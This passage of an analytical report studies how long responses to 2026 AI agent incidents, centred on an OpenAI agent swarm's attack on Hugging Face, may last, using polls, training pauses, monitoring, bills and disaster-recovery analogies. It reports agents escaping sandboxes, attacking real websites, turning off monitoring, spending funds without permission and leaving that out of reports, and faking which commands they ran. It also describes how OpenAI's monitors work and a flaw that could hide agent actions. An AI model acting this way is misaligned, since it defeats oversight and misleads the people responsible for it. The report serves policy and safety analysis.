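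OpenAI had a chance to catch the problem earlier. In late May one of its teams saw an agent reaching the internet without permission, but OpenAI, by its own account, did not yet understand what this meant for the safety of its tests. After the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the security team fixed the problems it could see, and the tests resumed. Nuclear operators had similarly failed to learn from the stuck valve at Davis-Besse before the accident at Three Mile Island.

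On July 29, the testing firm Irregular told OpenAI about another incident, in which one of OpenAI's models had attacked a real website during an exercise. OpenAI said that the fictional target shared its name with a real address and that a configuration error had left the test connected to the internet. At the end of July, Anthropic, a rival developer, announced that its models had broken into three organizations during tests. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and updated its framework for reporting them (Gibson 2026, *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework*).

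In early October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring. Later that month *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) described a research agent that spent test cryptocurrency without permission and left the spending out of its report. On November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified.

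### Polls before and after July

In a March Quinnipiac University poll, 55% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from the previous April (Birnbaum, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*). At that rate, about one point a month, the share would have grown another four or five points between July and early December even without the incidents. A researcher who used the year before July as a fixed baseline would wrongly attribute that growth to the incidents.

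Reuters/Ipsos asked Americans the same question twice after the intrusion. In August, 36% saw AI as having a negative effect on society, and in September 39% did. With samples of about 1,000 people, the three-point difference could easily be chance. Both polls came after OpenAI's announcement, so they don't show whether it changed anyone's mind.

Older polls can easily be mistaken for a reaction to the incidents. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys that recruited people at random, four of which finished interviewing before July 21. In one of those four, by the Pew Research Center, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. Pew published the survey on September 16, when the incidents were in the news, but had interviewed people in June.

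The fifth was an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, in which 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026). This figure can't be compared with the 39% in September's Reuters/Ipsos poll, because offering a middle answer changes the results. When Pew offered one, 37% of people chose it.

Questions about human extinction show how misleading such comparisons can be. In September, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In the October poll, 33% said there was a high risk of extinction. The October question required a stronger view, so the lower figure doesn't show that fear fell between the two polls.

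One result in the October poll may reflect the incidents. Asked about a list of possible dangers from AI, 73% of people saw a high risk that it would hack secure computer systems, and 65% saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs. People may have put hacking first because they had just read about it, as the availability view predicts. But without an earlier poll that used the same list, nobody can tell whether hacking had moved up.

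CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 American adults in mid-September, and most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), respondents wanted to slow AI development, but very few wanted to stop it completely, partly because most thought the United States had to compete with China.

Internet searches and news stories would measure attention more directly than opinion polls, but researchers would have to separate AI safety from other AI news. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) opens with a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and the company's chip sales to China. A simple count of AI stories could have risen that month even if interest in the July intrusion had fallen sharply.

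### AI in the November elections

AI was an issue in the midterm elections, mostly because of the data centers that run it. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centers. Still, the economy and the state of democracy ranked above AI among voters' concerns in the CBS News exit poll (2026).

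This is weak evidence that voters were reacting to the incidents. In March, before any of them, 65% of Americans already opposed a data center in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. The ballot measures were also concentrated in Ohio. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) counts 21 there and points out that some only changed zoning or approval rules. Cato generally opposes such regulation, but the concentration in Ohio does make the total a weaker measure of national opinion.

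Voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed data centers near them, while those who expected it to help society were more open to one, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). So an incident that made people more suspicious of AI could have added some votes against data centers.

### Short pauses

Right after the intrusion, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then decided whether each kind of work could safely resume. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behavior, for the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on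 hold until August 28.

OpenAI slowed down partly because of the intrusion, but it also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. It might have slowed down for that reason alone.

Anthropic responded similarly, halting cybersecurity tests by outside firms and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it announced on August 31.

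OpenAI paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. A Reuters story by Singh gives the date as September 2, but the Press Trust of India gave September 20 when OpenAI disclosed the incident. September 20 is much more likely because it was a Sunday, and a Fortune headline soon afterward said the agents had escaped "last weekend". Singh's date may be missing a zero.

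Training resumed on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause therefore lasted at most 11 days if the incident happened on September 20, or at most 29 days if it happened on September 2.

These pauses ended much faster than flood insurance spikes, but that is weak evidence that concern had faded. OpenAI stopped training to strengthen its defenses, used teams of agents to look for ways out of the restricted environments, and restarted after fixing the flaws they found. A family that drops its flood insurance has no similar protection to replace it. Still, OpenAI decided for itself when the defenses were good enough, and it had reason to hurry, since by its own account the new security work had brought "great cost and delays".

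OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within the scope of its tasks, but continued work on a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. By November, it was describing the successor's defenses in *Combatting adversarial distillation*.

### Controls that outlived the pauses

Before the intrusion, OpenAI concentrated on the work it considered most dangerous and did not monitor every training run in which a model used tools. It expanded its monitoring in August. When it resumed training in October, it barred internet access during the training of its most advanced models.

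The new system's detectors check the model's internal activity at every token, the small piece of text a model produces at each step. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine what the model did and why. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system alerts OpenAI's safety, security and research teams. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

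OpenAI estimates that monitoring models costs roughly 20% as much as running them, so a training project that spent $10 million running models would spend about another $2 million monitoring them. Experts put the computing cost of investigating the July intrusion at $4 million to $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), but that was a one-time expense. OpenAI has to keep paying for monitoring, even after months in which it finds nothing. No law requires the company to spend 20%, so it could spend less without anyone's permission.

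The ban on internet access was in force when OpenAI described it on October 23, and nothing reported since suggests that the company has lifted it or reduced its monitoring. It is less certain that the controls work. On October 22 METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, reported that their pilot review earlier in 2026 had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had fixed all the flaws affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified this.

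Outside evaluators may make it harder for OpenAI to cut back its safeguards quietly. In November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will assess the monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will test whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it. But OpenAI chose these evaluators, just as Equifax chooses the assessor who checks its security, and it controls their access.

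### Laws, bills and a voluntary accord

Officials drafted several of 2026's AI measures before the Hugging Face intrusion, so those measures can't be a response to it. Illinois signed its AI law on July 6, and California and New York had passed theirs before that. The table sorts the main measures by when they were drafted and whether companies have to obey them.

| Measure | Drafted before or after the intrusion | Binding on companies? |
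|---|---|---|
| Illinois AI law | Before (signed July 6) | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | Partly before (based on a June draft) | Only if it becomes law |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced after (July 23) | Only if it becomes law |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed after (September 29) | No |

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's announcement. The bill would require developers of the most expensive AI systems to keep the ability to shut them down. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day.

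The bill might not have covered the July intrusion that came just before it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill applies to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and to systems that companies offer to others. The intrusion began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. A bill that follows a disaster this quickly can easily miss what went wrong, though Congress could still amend it.

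The FRONTIER Act had a head start because its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, had already published a broader draft in June. As introduced, it would set federal rules for AI developers but stop states from adding their own rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, which could have weakened protection in states with stricter laws. In November Trahan outlined a new version that would override only the weaker state laws. It would also expand the reporting of safety incidents, according to Lau and colleagues. The events of 2026 may therefore have shaped the final bill more than its June origin suggests.

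Congress passed neither bill before the elections. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in mid-September, in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that the chance to act by then had essentially gone. Some of the senators' interest also came from an Anthropic researcher's resignation over his fears about AI, which was largely why a bipartisan group was negotiating a safety bill in September, as LaCasse (2026) reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

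The White House accord took less time, perhaps because it required less. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement. They promised internal controls and outside audits, but no court can enforce the promises. The accord has still had some effect, since OpenAI says its agreements with the four evaluators help meet its commitments.

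States have also used their existing powers. On August 3, 15 of them demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). California's lawsuit relies on existing state laws against public nuisances and unfair competition. Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he calls risky. If he wins, the company could face a binding court order like those that followed large data breaches.

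In November, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to investigate the causes of future incidents and help write bills. This gives at least one group in the new Congress a reason to keep returning to the subject. But a caucus has no power over companies, and new laws are far from certain because Democrats will control Congress while a Republican remains president.

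### Why nobody can measure the decay yet

A steady stream of incidents can hide rapid decay. Suppose an incident adds 10 points to some measure of attention, and half of that disappears each month. Four months later, less than one point is left. But if a similar incident becomes public every month, the measure is at 19 points just after the fifth, almost twice its first peak. Someone looking only at the total would think attention was building, even though people were losing interest in each incident within weeks. Louisiana's flood insurance figures have the same problem.

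Slow decay would be just as hard to see. Choi and colleagues' results imply that a spike in voluntary flood insurance has a half-life of about two years. At that rate, a spike shrinks by only 13% in five months. If the incidents had raised the share of worried Americans by 10 points, the share would have fallen by 1.3 points so far, less than the margin of error in most polls.

Gallagher could compare flooded towns with towns that had not flooded, but the AI incidents were national news, so there is no unaffected group of Americans to use as a comparison. The elections, the fight over data centers and the Nvidia scandal also happened in the same five months, which makes the effects of the incidents harder to isolate.

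Many of the AI incidents became public because OpenAI reviewed its models' past activity after July, whereas floods are noticed without anyone searching for them. By late October the review had led OpenAI to notify more than 100 organizations. The later disclosures were therefore partly a result of the first one. If OpenAI searched less thoroughly next year, it would find fewer incidents and the public would hear less about them, even if its agents behaved no better.

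## What the disaster record predicts for an AI incident

Older disasters give a rough idea of how quickly the response to the AI incidents of 2026 will fade. They also provide evidence on a disagreement that began years before the incidents. Some people working on AI safety expected a warning shot to create a lasting opportunity for regulation, while others expected a brief or misdirected response.

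### Soares and his critics

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. His *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022) uses COVID-19 to judge how governments respond to warnings. He thought that after such a pandemic it should have been fairly easy to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter viruses in ways that can make them more dangerous. By his account, only a handful of researchers wanted to do this work, often with public money, yet governments kept funding it. Soares expected even less from an AI warning shot, because AI companies have far more money at stake and the danger is harder to explain.

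Part of Soares's example has since changed. In May 2025, President Trump suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a new policy. The suspension came five years after the pandemic began and is far short of the global ban Soares had in mind, but it shows that a government can act on a warning long after seeming to ignore it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, replied to Soares that COVID-19 was only one case and that a government can fail at one task but succeed at a harder one. Even so, he suggested only about a 10% chance of a sensible government response to AI. Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post listed events to which governments had responded firmly, such as the September 11 attacks and the Y2K computer bug. Someone else who replied to Soares recalled a researcher's conclusion that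 things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them. That supports Soares's argument, because many people want AI.

A strong response can also go in the wrong direction. One commenter pointed out that when scientists warned Western governments about nuclear weapons, the governments built them as fast as they could. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* uses the example of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. Congress passed a major education law within a year and roughly tripled the National Science Foundation's budget by 1959. Much of that response lasted, but its purpose was to catch up with a rival. An AI incident could similarly persuade governments that AI is powerful and that they need more of it.

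Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, who both work on AI safety, thought Soares was looking in the wrong place. They expected a warning shot to matter mainly by changing what AI companies do. Two other replies put numbers on the steps between a warning shot and a good outcome:

| | Thomas Larsen | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| A warning shot happens | under 10% | 75% |
| If it does, people respond usefully | 80% | 17.5% (a 50% chance of a good plan × a 35% chance of enough influence) |
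| The response is enough | 70% | 5% |

If the July intrusion counts as a warning shot, the first step has already happened. The probabilities of the remaining steps multiply to 56% for Larsen and 0.9% for Lifland. The figures differ partly because Lifland counted only cases in which the warning shot turned a catastrophe into a good outcome, while Larsen included cases that might have gone well anyway.

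Holly Elmore, founder of the advocacy group PauseAI US, argues in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* that the response to an AI incident depends on work done beforehand. She imagines an AI system that kills thousands of intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a bad software update, and by the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest. She thinks people will recognize a warning only if they already know what it would mean and what to do next.

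The slow pace of major legislation makes preparation more important. A commenter with experience of policy work wrote that activists normally allow six to ten years to pass a major law. With a half-life of two years, at most an eighth of the response to an incident would be left by the time the law passed.

### What people wrote after July

Soares did not become more hopeful. He wrote a New York Times op-ed on why the intrusion mattered, according to the newsletter Against Moloch. A letter from 1,386 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to control the pace of AI development. But Soares called it too little, too late, as the blogger Scott Alexander paraphrased him in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. Alexander welcomed the letter because it made a slowdown a respectable position inside the companies.

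Ajeya Cotra, one of three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, had expected to find that a few agents had escaped separately, but found about 700 working together on it. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she called it a major warning shot and possibly the last clear one, since later groups of agents might hide their activity better. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that his worry about humans losing a conflict with machines "just went up" (*Import AI 471*, 2026).

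Others were unmoved. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, told Mounk that the danger of AI wiping out humanity was "a made-up risk" that came mainly from science fiction. An article in Lawfare argued that OpenAI's apology also advertised how capable its models were. The writer Gwern Branwen had anticipated such disagreement after an earlier chatbot scandal. In a passage quoted in a reply to Elmore, he wrote that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", and that the same event can look like a warning to one person and an easily fixed bug to another.

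Hubinger and Shah's prediction has been the most accurate so far. OpenAI paused training and expanded its monitoring within weeks, while Congress passed neither of the main AI bills before the elections. Soares has also been right so far that governments would be slow. But some of the industry's response addressed the narrower problem of defending against cyberattacks. More than 100 companies signed a nonbinding pledge to work together against AI-driven cyberattacks, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Nvidia formed an alliance of more than 40 organizations to share security tools. Better defenses would help the next company in Hugging Face's position, but they would do less to stop a developer from losing control of its own agents.

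### Four explanations, four forecasts

If people forget, attention to the July intrusion should fade quickly, because it hurt nobody and produced few memorable pictures. The closest comparison is California's small earthquakes, which raised insurance purchases for about a year. Spending driven by managers' alarm should fade too, as cash reserves shrank at firms that hurricanes had narrowly missed. New incidents or vivid accounts of old ones would prolong both the attention and the spending.

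Alarm about AI has faded before. In 2023, more than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and legislators drafted bills. Then "we moved on", according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). That alarm followed the release of impressive chatbots, not an accident, so it is only a rough precedent for the response to an AI incident.

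If people learn from the record of past incidents, an AI incident should raise their estimate of the risk a lot, because the record is short. Under the homeowner's formula from the learning view, someone who starts with the same belief of 10% a year would estimate 1/15, or 6.7%, after five years without an incident. One incident would raise her estimate to 2/16, or 12.5%. The gap between her estimate and that of someone who saw no incident would take another 16 quiet years to halve. But if people discount old AI incidents as quickly as they seem to discount floods, the gap would halve in two to four years. A public register of incidents might slow this decline by keeping older evidence in view. Spending would follow these estimates if managers learned in the same way.

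If rules and prices matter most, spending on precautions can continue after attention fades or stop before it does. A company would keep monitoring its models as long as monitoring was cheap, or as long as a customer, insurer or regulator checked. OpenAI's monitoring costs about a fifth as much as running its models, so the cost rises as the business grows, even if nothing goes wrong. A training pause costs more every week because it delays new products, so it would probably end first.

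On the lock-in view, attention after an AI incident has to last only until a government passes a law or a company builds something hard to undo. That measure could then continue for decades. Voluntary spending would not be locked in this way unless a contract or court order required it. Specific standards, dedicated funding and scheduled reviews would make protection last longer, as they did in the Netherlands.

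### Matching AI measures to older cases

These forecasts differ mainly because the measures differ. The table pairs four kinds of measure with the closest AI equivalents.

| Kind of measure | Reference case | How long it lasted | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly choice | Flood insurance after a flood | Half gone in about 2–4 years | Training pause |
| Company budget | Extra cash after a nearby hurricane | Half gone in 6–12 months | Monitoring budget |
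| Statute with deadlines | California's 1994 hospital law | Still in force, but with extended deadlines | Law requiring outside audits |
| Physical works | Dutch Delta Works | Built over 44 years and still in use | Secure data center or test facility |

A training pause, like a flood insurance policy, ends unless someone keeps renewing it. A household usually pays hundreds of dollars a year for insurance, but an AI company that pauses may fall behind its rivals. That risk helps explain why the pauses of 2026 lasted only weeks.

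Monitoring may last longer than the cash reserves did. A company can spend cash without changing how anyone works, but to stop monitoring, it has to switch off software and reassign staff. Boards were still strengthening their oversight of risk in the third year after data breaches. The White House accord's promise of outside audits is unenforceable, so it should be grouped with company budgets rather than statutes.

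Flood insurance renewals illustrate how a safety budget could shrink. Suppose a company starts 100 safety projects of equal cost after an incident, and managers renew them at the same rates as households that bought flood insurance in 2001. About 73 projects would be left after one year, 49 after two and 20 after eight. More than half of the cuts would come in the first two years, and a project that survived them would have a good chance of continuing. Nobody has shown that managers cancel safety projects at this rate.

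### When incidents keep coming

Suppose each incident restores the response to full strength, and the response then halves every two years. If incidents are *g* years apart, the response falls to 2^(−*g*/2) of full strength just before the next one.

| Time between incidents | Lowest level | Average level |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 84% | 92% |
| 1 year | 71% | 85% |
| 2 years | 50% | 72% |
| 4 years | 25% | 54% |
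| 6 years | 12.5% | 42% |

If incidents happen every year, the response never falls below about 71% of its peak. Declared floods in the median American county are six years apart on average, so a town's flood response would have time to shrink to an eighth of its peak.

AI incidents have recently been much more frequent than that. According to 80,000 Hours, models took 19 unauthorized actions against real targets in 10 of 122 runs of the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests. If the public treated every such report as a new warning, the response would hardly fade. But that response would depend on continued failures, so it would start to shrink as soon as the safeguards worked.

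### How AI incidents differ from floods

Companies release more capable AI models every few months, whereas a river's flood risk changes slowly. New models can cause new incidents, which should make attention last longer than it does after a flood. *Preparing for a warning shot* suggests that a model might make a clumsy early attempt to gain control because it expects its developer to replace it soon. But people can dismiss an incident as the fault of a model that no longer exists.

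Protection also becomes inadequate sooner when the risk grows quickly. If the damage an escaped AI system could do doubled every year, a developer would have to halve the chance of an escape every year to keep the expected loss constant. Dutch dikes need the same improvement only about every 35 years.

Because only a few developers make the important decisions, their safeguards may not decline smoothly. When a third of households drop their insurance, the other two-thirds remain protected, but one careless AI developer could cause a disaster that affects everyone. Suppose five developers adopt a safeguard, and each has a 73% chance of keeping it after a year, the rate at which households keep new flood policies. The chance that all five still have it is 0.73⁵, or 21%, after one year and 3% after two. This assumes that they decide independently, but a small group can also agree to monitor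 one another, as American nuclear operators did. Having few decision-makers therefore makes both very short and very long responses more likely.

Competition makes companies drop voluntary safeguards sooner. An AI company that slows down may lose customers and staff to its rivals, whereas a family that buys flood insurance faces no such risk from neighbors who go without. Alexander estimates that removing any one company would slow AI progress by less than 10%, because its researchers and computing power would go elsewhere. He therefore wants companies to support a coordinated slowdown instead of stopping alone. Safeguards should last longer if they are cheap or if every developer must adopt them.

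Penalties have to be large enough to change this calculation. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #179 Part 2* that a company might be able to afford the AI Kill Switch Act's maximum fine, about $7.3 billion over a full year, if the alternative is shutting down its model. He thinks a court's power to order compliance would matter more.

Unlike a flood, harm from AI can be hard to notice or attribute. The newsletter Attack Surface AI uses "clean warning shots" for incidents in which AI is unambiguously at the center. The July intrusion became one largely because Hugging Face reported it. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* argues that the public might never have learned of it otherwise. According to Platformer, OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose as much detail as it later did. In May and June, OpenAI's agents made about 17,000 edits to a German programming wiki, but outside researchers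 did not publish the evidence until September.

Future incidents may be harder to detect. In about 7% of the transcripts that Cotra and her colleagues examined, agents had pretended to run one command while running another. If incidents happened every year but the public learned of only one in six, the response would decay as if they were six years apart, falling to 12.5% of its peak before the public learned of the next one. Poor attribution therefore shortens public attention, which compulsory reporting would prolong.

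Familiarity could also weaken the response to later incidents. Saunders reports in *AIPolitics 25* that an OpenAI employee told TIME the intrusion felt like a big warning shot to outsiders, but that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". The employees who saw the most warnings had apparently become used to them. Similarly, companies near hurricanes stopped adding cash by the third storm.

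Suppose incidents happen yearly and, because of familiarity, each restores the response to only 80% of its previous peak. The fifth would bring the response back to 41% of its original strength, and it would fall to 29% before the sixth. Without familiarity, it would still be at 71% by then. The flood evidence partly conflicts with this assumption, since Choi and colleagues found a larger response when two floods came in consecutive years. A later AI incident that did much more damage would probably also restore attention, however many small ones came before it.

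The date of an incident may not be the best starting point for measuring the response. In his last New York Times column, which Infobae published as *El mundo está hablando de los peligros de la IA* (2026), Kevin Roose credits an Anthropic employee's resignation in September with drawing the world's attention to the danger. The resignation came days after new details of the July attack. If Roose is right, attention peaked weeks after OpenAI's announcement, and anyone counting from July would mistake the slow rise for slow decay.

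### How long the response might last

The following ranges are judgments based on a few imperfect comparisons. They describe the response to one incident, assuming no later incident renews it.

| Response | Likely duration | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Extra public attention | Half-life of 4–12 months | Small earthquakes and the AI alarm of 2023 |
| Training pause | Weeks to a few months | The pauses of 2026 and the pressure of competition |
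| Voluntary safety spending | Half-life of 6 months to 4 years | Cash after hurricanes and flood insurance |
| Binding audit law | Decades, but possibly weaker within 3–10 years | Offshore drilling rules and California's insurance law |
| Secure facility | Decades for the building, perhaps only a few years for its protection without upgrades | Delta Works, adjusted for faster change in AI |

The range for attention assumes that a response becomes too small to notice when about an eighth of it is left, which takes three half-lives. The response to small earthquakes disappeared after about a year, which implies a half-life of four months. The alarm of 2023 had faded within about three years, which implies a half-life of a year or less. The July intrusion was more serious than either, so the upper half of the range seems more likely.

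For voluntary spending, competition and the growing cost of monitoring lower the estimate, while frequent incidents and outside evaluators raise it. The range is wide because there is no good reason to expect these effects to cancel exactly. For laws, the lower figure comes from the offshore drilling rule, which the government loosened after three years, and the upper figure comes from California's earthquake insurance law, which legislators weakened after ten. The estimate for secure facilities is the least certain because none of the older cases involved a danger that could search for weaknesses in the defenses.

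OpenAI could help narrow the range of possible half-lives for voluntary spending by publishing what it spends on monitoring each year. About 6% of the increase since July 2026 would remain by July 2028 if the half-life is six months, compared with about 71% if it is four years.
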